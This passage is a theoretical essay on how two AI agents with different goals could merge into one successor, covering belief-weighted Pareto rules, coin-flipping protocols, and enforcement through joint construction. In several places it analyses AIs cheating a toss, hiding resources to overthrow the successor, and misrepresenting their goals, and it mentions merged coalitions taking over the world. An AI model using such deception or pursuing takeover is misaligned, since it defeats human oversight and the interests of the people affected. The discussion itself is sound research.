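- E₁[U₁ | o, a, x] is the first agent's expected utility, by its own beliefs, if the successor now does x and then continues with its policy.

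The terms with a 2 are the same quantities for the second agent. The successor therefore judges each agent's prospects by that agent's own beliefs and gives more weight to whichever agent has predicted its observations better.

The proof starts from the separating line that earlier justified weighted sums. That argument still works if each axis shows one agent's expected utility under its own beliefs, so a Pareto optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]. We can split this total into one part for each observation o the successor might make, w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o]. The successor can choose its response to each observation separately, so it maximises each part. If the agents share their beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are equal and cancel, which leaves the ordinary weighted sum with fixed weights.

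In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

A robot with fixed weights can't base its choice on the colour. It gives Alice the cake if her weight is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if her weight is below 1/3, and otherwise splits it. Under Critch's rule, weights that start equal become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob after red. Giving Alice everything then scores 27, compared with 20 for an even split and 3 for giving Bob everything.

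Neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour of the cake. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares the colour to a piece of trivia. Two people may not care what year Michael Jackson was born, but once they bet $100 on it, whoever settles the bet needs to know.

The successor can follow this rule and still be an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Critch introduces a hidden variable B, which is 1 with probability w₁ and 2 with probability w₂. The value of B determines which agent's beliefs about the world are correct and whether U₁ or U₂ is the correct goal. The successor never observes B, but it can use its observations as evidence about B, and updating by Bayes' rule shifts the weights exactly as the formula requires. The merged agent therefore has a utility function, provided that its outcomes include B. However, B is fictional, because nothing in the world makes one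 goal correct. Critch acknowledges that many people would say this confuses facts with values.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* tested the rule in a small grid world. One principal (a party the agent acts for) wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed its moves fail with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplies the ratio of the second principal's weight to the first's by 0.8, so eight successes reduce that ratio to about 17% of its starting value.

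In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had assigned this failure zero probability, so its weight fell to zero. That weight can never recover, because every later probability is multiplied by zero. An agent about to merge in this way should be very careful about what it considers impossible.

The researchers also estimated what the losing principal expected at each step. In the first run, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. The researchers worried that a losing party might want to end the cooperation at that point. The clip agent and the staple agent are better protected against this, because the loser has already handed over its resources by then.

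### A coin the agents disagree about

Suppose the clip agent gives heads a probability of 0.6 and the staple agent gives it 0.4. They build a successor with equal starting weights, and it watches the toss.

| Result | Weight on clips | Weight on staples | Score for clips | Score for staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.570 | 0.376 |
| Tails | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.380 | 0.564 |

The successor makes clips after heads and staples after tails, although it has no instruction to randomise or obey a coin. It switches goals when the weight on clips crosses 0.497, and heads moves the weight above that point while tails moves it below. Each agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the outcome that favours it, so the clip agent expects 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 and the staple agent expects 0.6 × 0.94 = 0.564. With a coin they both considered fair, they would expect only 0.475 and 0.47.

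This bargain is also much more robust than the tie under a fixed weighted sum. It works for any starting weight on clips between about 0.40 and 0.60. After tails, the successor keeps making staples even if their chance of success turns out to be only 0.64. On a graph of what each agent expects by its own beliefs, following the coin is now a corner beyond the straight line between the successor that always makes clips and the one that always makes staples, so it is the best choice under many weights.

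The successor also has no incentive to rig the coin. Following an honest toss scores 0.567 at the start. If the successor fixed the coin on heads, both agents would expect heads, so the result would be no evidence about B, and the best available score would be 0.475.

Each agent would prefer more tosses. Suppose each is certain that the coin has a 0.6 chance of landing in its favor, so that earlier tosses don't change its estimate, and the successor adopts the objective of the agent that wins the most tosses. With three tosses, each agent gives itself a 0.648 chance of being selected. This rises to about 0.75 with 11 tosses and about 0.98 with 101. Both agents are then almost sure they will be selected, although only one can be.

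### Agreement for opposite reasons

Even with one toss, the two agents' estimates of their own chances of success add up to 1.134. The probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1, so at least one agent is mistaken. If heads really has a probability of 0.6, the staple agent's chance of success in the merger is 0.376, which is worse than its 0.4 chance in a war, and it would have refused to merge if it had known this.

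Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that unanimity has no moral force when people agree for contradictory reasons. Under the Pareto principle, a planner should prefer whatever everyone prefers. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rapidly modernising neighbour. Some dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. Others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without changing it. Their reasons contradict each other, so an organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge learns very little from their unanimity.

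Mongin's formal example has the same structure as the disputed coin. One person thinks an event is likely and prefers the prize given if it happens, while the other thinks it is unlikely and prefers the prize given if it doesn't. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* illustrates the idea with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Likewise, if each agent believed it would win a war with probability 0.6, both would prefer war to the merger, even with the disputed coin.

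Mongin's argument concerns a planner who wants a good reason to act for others, while merging agents need only each other's consent. But each agent has a selfish reason to ask why the other disagrees, since the other may know something it doesn't. Mongin cites Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that two agents with the same prior can't hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge. If the clip agent and the staple agent share a prior, an honest conversation about the coin should therefore end their disagreement and the extra expected utility that came from it, whereas agents with different priors could keep disagreeing.

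Critch's theorem assumes that the two agents have already finished discussing their beliefs. Critch lists what happens during that discussion as an open problem, and suggests that an agent might accept a lower starting weight in exchange for the other's information. Agents may also have an incentive to misreport their beliefs.

Averaging beliefs is a poor substitute for sharing information. Suppose one agent has learned that horse 1 can't win a three-horse race and splits its probability equally between horses 2 and 3. The other has ruled out horse 2 and splits its probability equally between horses 1 and 3. Their average gives horse 3 a probability of 1/2, although together they know enough to be sure that it will win. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses this problem and notes that a geometric average of the beliefs avoids it.

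### Why one set of beliefs and one goal are not enough

Could the successor have a single probability for heads and a single utility function over clips and staples, and still respect what the agents agree on? Ignore the small risk of failure and compare following the coin with doing the reverse, which means staples on heads and clips on tails. Both agents prefer to follow it. If the successor gives heads a probability of q, clips a utility of a and staples a utility of b, it shares that preference only when

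(2q − 1)(a − b) > 0

The merged agent has to share both the belief and the preference of the same original agent. Either it thinks heads is more likely and prefers clips, as the clip agent does, or it thinks tails is more likely and prefers staples, as the staple agent does.

Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and Mongin in the 1990s proved general versions of this result. When people's beliefs and utilities differ enough, a planner who satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility and respects every unanimous preference (the Pareto principle) must treat one person as a kind of dictator. Under a stronger form of the Pareto principle, no rule meets both requirements.

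Even if the agents' beliefs are vaguer, a planner can't always give weight to both. Suppose the clip agent considers any probability of heads from 0.45 to 0.6 plausible, and the staple agent any from 0.4 to 0.55. If neither distinguishes among the probabilities in its range, a planner whose own beliefs stay within the overlap can give weight to both agents. But suppose each finds one probability most plausible, say 0.52 for one and 0.48 for the other. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves that the planner must then ignore one of them, however small the gap. Nakamura notes a similar condition in related models of markets, where people can reach a Pareto optimal allocation without bets only if there is some probability they all find most plausible.

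Many economists respond by weakening the Pareto principle. Mongin considers applying it only where people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind their preference. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) examines a principle limited to choices where everyone has the same tastes over the relevant outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a choice between clips and staples, where the two agents' tastes differ. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* limits its principle to cases where beliefs agree, and derives a planner that averages people's beliefs and adds their utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1.

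That may suit a planner who doesn't need anyone's permission and can dismiss an agreement as spurious. But the clip agent and the staple agent can each veto the merger, so each will accept only a merger that looks good by its own beliefs. The staple agent refuses this one, because the successor makes clips whichever way the coin lands.

### Rewriting beliefs as utilities

One proposal in forum discussions of AI mergers is to describe both agents as having the same beliefs and put the whole difference into their utility functions. This is possible because scaling up an agent's utilities after heads affects its choices in the same way as raising the odds it assigns to heads.

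In the running example, both agents now treat the coin as fair. The clip agent multiplies its utilities by 1.2 after heads and 0.8 after tails, and the staple agent does the opposite. With equal weights, the successor's utility function is

- 0.6U₁ + 0.4U₂ after heads
- 0.4U₁ + 0.6U₂ after tails

These are Critch's shifted weights, written as a fixed utility function over histories. The function resembles the coin-conditional one, except that the losing side keeps some weight. It must also assign weights to histories in which the successor rigs the coin. If the weights above applied there too, rigging the coin to land heads would score 0.57, compared with 0.567 for an honest toss. Since both agents expect heads from a coin rigged that way, the correct weights in those histories are equal, which removes the incentive to rig it.

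The method fails for anything to which one agent assigns zero probability. The proposed fix is to give the other agent all the weight in that case, as Critch's rule does.

If differences in belief are differences in what agents care about, Mongin's objection is much weaker. The clip agent would care more about the worlds with heads, the staple agent would care more about those with tails, and both would gain from an honest trade. But the two descriptions predict different responses to new evidence. Learning that the coin is fair should sway an agent that believed heads was more likely, but not one that cared more about heads. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* makes the related point that axioms which mention beliefs are meaningful only if those beliefs are part of the agent's actual reasons.

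The difference matters to the merger because the successor can investigate. Suppose the clip agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the coin has two heads, and the staple agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it has two tails. Each otherwise considers the coin fair, so their probabilities of heads are 0.6 and 0.4, as before. The successor examines the coin and finds it fair. Both agents gave this result a probability of 0.8, so their weights remain equal, a toss can no longer shift them, and the successor makes clips.

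The successor has a reason to examine the coin, because doing so raises its initial score from 0.567 to 0.569. But if the successor would examine it, the staple agent expects a score of only 0.188 and refuses to merge. The disputed coin can replace a rule for randomising only while the agents disagree about it. If the evidence may favour neither agent, they still need an ordinary coin and a reason for the successor to obey it.

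Critch recognises that the recursion leaves ties undecided, and suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier becomes curved and the ties disappear.

Dai has suggested that Critch's argument may not apply to updateless agents, but admits to not having thought about it for long. Dai expects merging AIs to use decision procedures that are closed under merging, meaning that two agents with such a procedure can merge into a successor that also has it. An updateless agent is a good candidate because it compares policies using only the product of each history's probability and utility. Adding the two agents' products with fixed weights gives the successor one number for each history, which is all it needs to choose a policy in the same way.

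Such a successor never has to revise its weights, but it still makes clips after heads and staples after tails. So the suggestion, if right, changes how we describe the successor more than what the agents get from it. Dai also made an exception for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts an agent could calculate but hasn't. If two AIs used a distant digit of pi as their disputed coin, one of the two results they consider possible would be mathematically impossible, and Critch's theorem has no rule for weighing it.

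## Do AI systems meet the conditions for such a merger?

So far the clip agent and the staple agent have had a coin they both trust, a way to hold the loser to the result, and goals simple enough to state in a sentence. AI systems that wanted to merge would have to meet these conditions themselves.

### A coin that neither side controls

Two agents in the same place can watch a physical coin. Agents far apart need a protocol, and the cryptographer Manuel Blum described one in 1981 in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*. His example was a divorcing couple in different cities who want to toss for the car, but neither will believe the other's report of the result.

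The clip agent and the staple agent could use the same method:

1. Commit: the clip agent picks heads or tails at random and sends its choice in a locked form. The staple agent can't read it, and the clip agent can't change it.
2. Guess: the staple agent announces heads or tails.
3. Reveal: the clip agent sends the key. The successor makes staples if the guess was right and clips if it was wrong.

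If either agent chooses at random, the guess is right with probability 1/2, whatever the other agent does.

The lock works only if a certain calculation is too hard to carry out. Depending on the kind of lock, an agent with unlimited computing power could either read the other's choice early or reveal its own choice as either value. Two AIs that can't judge each other's abilities might therefore prefer to flip the coin using a device they build together, or radio noise from a distant star that both can measure and neither can influence.

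The clip agent can cheat more simply by leaving the toss unfinished. It learns the result as soon as it hears the guess, so if it has lost, it can withhold the key and claim the connection failed. If a revealed result binds both agents but an unfinished toss returns them to war, the clip agent gets 0.95 when it wins and 0.4 when it loses, an average of 0.675. The staple agent gets 0 or 0.4, an average of 0.2. That is less than the 0.4 it would get from war, so it refuses to play.

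The agents could instead agree that whoever stops has lost. Since they want opposite results, neither would then gain by stopping. But something has to enforce the forfeit, as a court could for Blum's couple, and distinguish an agent that quits from one whose connection failed. Otherwise either agent could win by cutting the other's connection.

In 1986 the computer scientist Richard Cleve proved a limit on two-party coin-flipping protocols in which an agent must still settle on a result if the other agent quits. In a protocol with r rounds, one of the two can always shift the probability of some result by an amount on the order of 1/r, however good the cryptography.

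In the proof, each agent always has a fallback result, which it would announce if the other stopped sending messages. Before any messages, the two fallbacks are independent, so if both are fair they match half the time. After the last message they always match. Over r rounds of two messages each, at least one message must therefore raise the chance of a match by 1/(4r) or more. Around that message, one agent knows something about the result that the other's fallback doesn't yet reflect, and it can exploit this by choosing when to stop.

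The forfeit rule is consistent with Cleve's theorem because an agent can still bias the toss, but only by forfeiting one it would have won.

Without a forfeit rule, the two agents can still tolerate some bias. The staple agent prefers the merger to war if the chance of clips is at most 0.574, so the clip agent could bias a fair coin by about 0.07 in its own favour before the staple agent would rather fight. More rounds reduce the bias, and cryptographers have since found protocols that match Cleve's bound up to a constant factor. Staking everything on one flip doesn't magnify a small bias either, since the staple agent loses 0.0094 in expected utility if the chance of staples falls by 0.01. But a single flip leaves no later chance to punish a cheat, so the agents can't rely on reputation.

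### Holding the loser to the result

A commenter on *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* suggested that two sides fight only if they lack common knowledge of who would win. If they had it, they would agree to avoid the losses of a war. On this view, AIs that were better than humans at establishing such knowledge would fight less.

Dai replied that this assumes they can enforce agreements. Suppose everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each side $1 trillion. With enforcement, they could roll a ten-sided die instead, let A take over B on nine of the ten numbers, and save $1 trillion each. Without enforcement, A attacks anyway if it loses the roll. B's chance of being taken over is then

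0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

B would keep its independence with probability 0.1 in a war but only 0.01 if it agreed to the die roll, so it has a good reason to refuse. B could also fight after losing the roll, but then the roll would not settle the conflict. Paying B to surrender also fails, because A can take the payment back once it controls B.

The economists Baliga and Sjostrom make a similar point about human wars. The balance of power and disputed territory can't explain a war by themselves, because both sides could usually do better if the expected loser compensated the expected winner. Something must also prevent that settlement, and they name strategic behaviour in negotiations and the difficulty of enforcing peace agreements, which are incomplete contracts.

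The clip agent and the staple agent avoid this problem by handing all their resources to a jointly built machine before the toss, so the loser has nothing left to fight with. Dai calls such a transfer "secure joint construction" and credits the idea to Tim Freeman.

The transfer is dangerous because if one agent goes first, the other may not follow. One remedy suggested in an earlier discussion of such mergers was to program the new machine so that transferring leaves neither agent worse off. For example, it could use each agent's resources as that agent would have used them until both transfers are complete, and only then toss the coin. Another suggestion was to transfer everything gradually, so that neither agent has ever transferred much more than the other.

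A commenter on Dai's post thought AIs might find agreements harder to enforce than humans do, because a program can copy itself almost anywhere, while a person has a body and can't easily hide from a government. But a hidden copy of the staple agent would matter little without factories or weapons, so the agents mainly need to check for hidden resources.

Some cheating wouldn't ruin the merger. Suppose the staple agent hides enough to have a 0.1 chance, if the coin lands heads, of overthrowing the successor and making staples. Its expected utility rises from 0.47 to about 0.52, while the clip agent's falls from 0.475 to about 0.43. The clip agent would still rather merge than fight, even if it foresaw this.

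### Reading out a goal

The same discussion raised the more basic objection that advanced AIs may not have explicit utility functions. An AI might behave as if it maximised one, but the function could be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can write down. It would then be unclear what to average when merging two such systems.

Dai had offered the merging of utility functions only as an example, and answered that the AIs would need to isolate the parts of their networks that encode those functions, but not write the functions down. A successor could then optimise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs, although the agents would probably have to look inside the networks to settle the weights. If some AIs' goals couldn't be separated from the rest of their networks, Dai expected that other AIs could be nearly as intelligent with separable goals, and that these would be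 able to merge and would outcompete the rest.

Elsewhere Dai suggested that AIs could merge without utility functions, by negotiating a compromise between their values and jointly building a successor that holds it. The nearest human equivalent may be two people raising a child, which is slow and unreliable by comparison. Dai also thought that repeated self-improvement would probably lead AIs to adopt utility functions or some other stable representation of their values, since this protects them from drift and manipulation and makes coordination easier.

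These answers show that a merger is conceivable without explicit utility functions, but the claim about separable goals is a prediction about which designs will be competitive. Another commenter doubted that the ability to cooperate always wins, since in evolution an organism can do better by taking the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai replied that the relevant kind of cooperation comes with a mechanism that makes it mutual, so the argument again depends on enforcement.

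A coin flip requires much less than a weighted sum. If the agents flip before anyone builds a successor, they never have to combine their goals or put their utilities on a common scale. Each can supply its own design, perhaps a copy of its own network, and the construction process runs the clip agent's design on heads and the staple agent's on tails. Each agent has to verify only that the process will run its design faithfully if it wins, and neither has to understand the other's network.

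Two opaque AI systems could hold a winner-take-all coin flip long before they could average their objectives. They would still need some knowledge of each other to bargain over the odds, and a successor that looked after the loser's interests would have to know what those interests were.

### What language models prefer

Current language models are the obvious systems to examine for utility-like preferences. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested models of different sizes on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. They presented the outcomes in pairs, made the model choose which it preferred, and repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

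P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 1/2 when the two averages are equal and approaches 1 as the average for x rises above the average for y. Because of the variances, a model can answer inconsistently and still have a utility function in a loose sense.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled preferences formed a cycle. The researchers also asked about lotteries, which bear most directly on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. As capability increased, the value a model placed on a lottery came closer to the expected utility of the lottery's outcomes. Linear readouts of a model's internal activity also predicted the fitted utilities fairly well.

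This last result gives limited support to Dai's idea of isolating the part of a network that encodes its goals. A readout shows that the information is present, but not that the rest of the network uses it to make choices, or that anyone could extract it and give it to a successor.

When the researchers asked open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time. A successor that maximised the fitted function would therefore often choose differently from the model whose goals it was supposed to carry on.

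The forced choice is also open to criticism because a model with no view on a question must still pick an option. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' apparent values shifted considerably with the format of the question. They revisited the widely reported finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. When they added an option to value the lives equally, the model mostly chose it.

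The method partly imposes completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Averaging over both orders of the options has a similar effect, because a model that always picks whichever option is listed first looks indifferent, although it may have no attitude to either outcome.

These experiments measured how models that are now several generations old answered hypothetical questions. They make it plausible that trained networks can acquire fairly coherent preferences without anyone programming a utility function. An agent that hands over everything it controls in a merger would also need preferences that stay the same when the wording of a question changes.

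### Coalitions that aren't maximisers

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who had recently left OpenAI, argued in 2025 that groups of agents shouldn't try to become a single expected-utility maximiser. He pictures an agent as a coalition of cooperating and competing subagents, each of which may itself be a coalition, and calls this coalitional agency.

Ngo accepts that a coalition with a utility function is limited to a weighted sum of its members' utilities. He thinks this is too rigid because the sum doesn't protect each member's interests separately when something unforeseen happens. He considers a coin toss between two weighted sums fair but unstable, since the loser gains nothing by keeping the agreement.

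Ngo proposes that the members bargain over a procedure for making decisions instead of over the decisions themselves. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. An example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. He also suggests giving each member one type of decision, picking a member at random for each decision, or voting. For conflicts over values, he favours a random ballot, in which each option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes.

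The clip agent and the staple agent are a hard case for most of these procedures.

| Procedure | Result for the clip agent and the staple agent |
|---|---|
| One cuts the universe, the other chooses | The cutter gets 0. The chooser succeeds only if one piece is at least 60%. |
| Pick an agent at random for each small decision | Each gets about half the universe, so both get 0. |
| One random ballot for everything | A fair coin flip |

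The coin is again the only procedure in the table that is sure to help the clip agent and the staple agent. In a later exchange, a commenter worried that a coalition might collapse because its members could pick a leader at random. Ngo, apparently, replied that a random leader is very far from the Pareto frontier. That is true for members who would gain from sharing, but for these two agents a random leader is on the frontier.

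Ngo's proposal is more attractive for agents that face many decisions they can't foresee. He would have subagents settle disagreements about facts through an internal prediction market, which rewards accurate forecasts. They would bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward. He would have them vote on values because no later observation reveals whose values were correct. Ngo describes the proposal as vague and tentative, and acknowledges that members who can bargain before a random ballot have a reason to start from extreme positions to win concessions.

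One reader objected that two merging AIs should want to reach the Pareto frontier whatever else they want. They could do so by becoming an expected-utility maximiser, flipping a coin to choose which one where the frontier is flat. Ngo replied by comparing the merger to a marriage. If each spouse is responsible for some decisions and they can't always talk first, their choices will sometimes clash, which is inefficient. Making one spouse a dictator who promises to consider the other would remove the inefficiency, but the other has no reason to trust that promise. Countries tolerate inefficient democratic competition for similar reasons.

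Ngo's answer concerns mergers in which the original agents keep making the decisions. Dai pointed out that secure joint construction avoids this, because the agents build a new machine and then shut down. Ngo replied that this helps only if the agents' programs contain explicit utility functions to merge. That reply is fair if the new machine is meant to maximize a weighted sum of their utility functions. It is weaker if the agents toss a coin first, because the winner's network can then be copied into the new machine without anyone having to interpret it.

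His second reply, which also affects the coin flip, was that an agent could lie about its goals to get better terms and then rewrite itself to make the lie true. His example is an agent that demands more cake because it gets very angry without it.

Suppose the clip agent makes itself enjoy war, so that fighting is worth 0.5 to it instead of 0.4. It now insists on at least a 0.526 chance of clips. If the two agents again settle halfway between their limits, the chance of clips is 0.55 and the clip agent's chance of success rises from 0.473 to 0.523. But if it makes war worth 0.55, it needs a chance of at least 0.579, which is more than the staple agent will accept, so the two agents fight.

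Dai suggested basing the merger on each side's real utility function, which the other side might infer from records of how its opponent was trained. Ngo doubted this would be easy, because an equally intelligent opponent can put as much effort into deception as the other side puts into detecting it. A commenter thought AIs might develop a way to reveal their internals to each other under agreed conditions. The commenter compared this to the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly leaving some of each other's spies in place, so that the spies could report that no attack was under way if a radar gave a false alarm.

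### Pressure to simplify

Dai worries more about agents that are not expected-utility maximisers, including humans and AIs that share human values. If maximisers can merge easily, other agents have an incentive to become maximisers, either to join a coalition that is taking over the world or to defend against it. They would probably make this change before they understood what their utility functions ought to be. Agents with simple goals would also have an advantage, since two paperclip maximisers can explain their goals to each other far more easily than two people can.

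Ngo's first reaction was that AIs with explicit utility functions would be too weak to matter, much as hand-written symbolic AI lost out to deep learning. On reflection, he took the worry more seriously. Companies have something close to an explicit goal, shareholder value, which helps them raise money and buy one another. A marriage could unite Spain because the interests of two monarchs stood in for those of their countries. If a small council were deciding the future of advanced AI, a dictator could join in exchange for a seat, while a democracy might become bitterly divided over whom to send.

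He concluded that illegible goals are a bigger obstacle to merging than the lack of a utility function. An agent with a clear goal would be easier to merge with, even if it didn't maximise expected utility, than a neural network that maximised it in a way nobody could read.

A coin flip would remove some of the pressure to state one's values early. A person or an AI that is still unsure of its values could enter the coin flip as it is and, if it won, continue to run with its doubts intact. But it might have to accept an even chance of getting nothing. Anyone who would much rather have half the universe for certain than gamble for all of it will want to share, and sharing requires saying what a share is worth. So the pressure would fall mostly on agents with moderate goals.

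Dai asked Ngo why he was optimistic that complicated agents could withstand competition. Ngo answered that the size of the universe leaves a lot of room for deals, and that few existing agents want their goals simplified, so they share a reason to limit competition that would force them to do so. He also hoped for a "generational contract", under which powerful agents spend some resources on the values of their weaker predecessors so that each generation has less reason to fight the next. Another participant agreed that agents might not need to simplify their goals, but was not persuaded by the argument about the size of the universe, because an agent whose utility is linear in resources always wants more.
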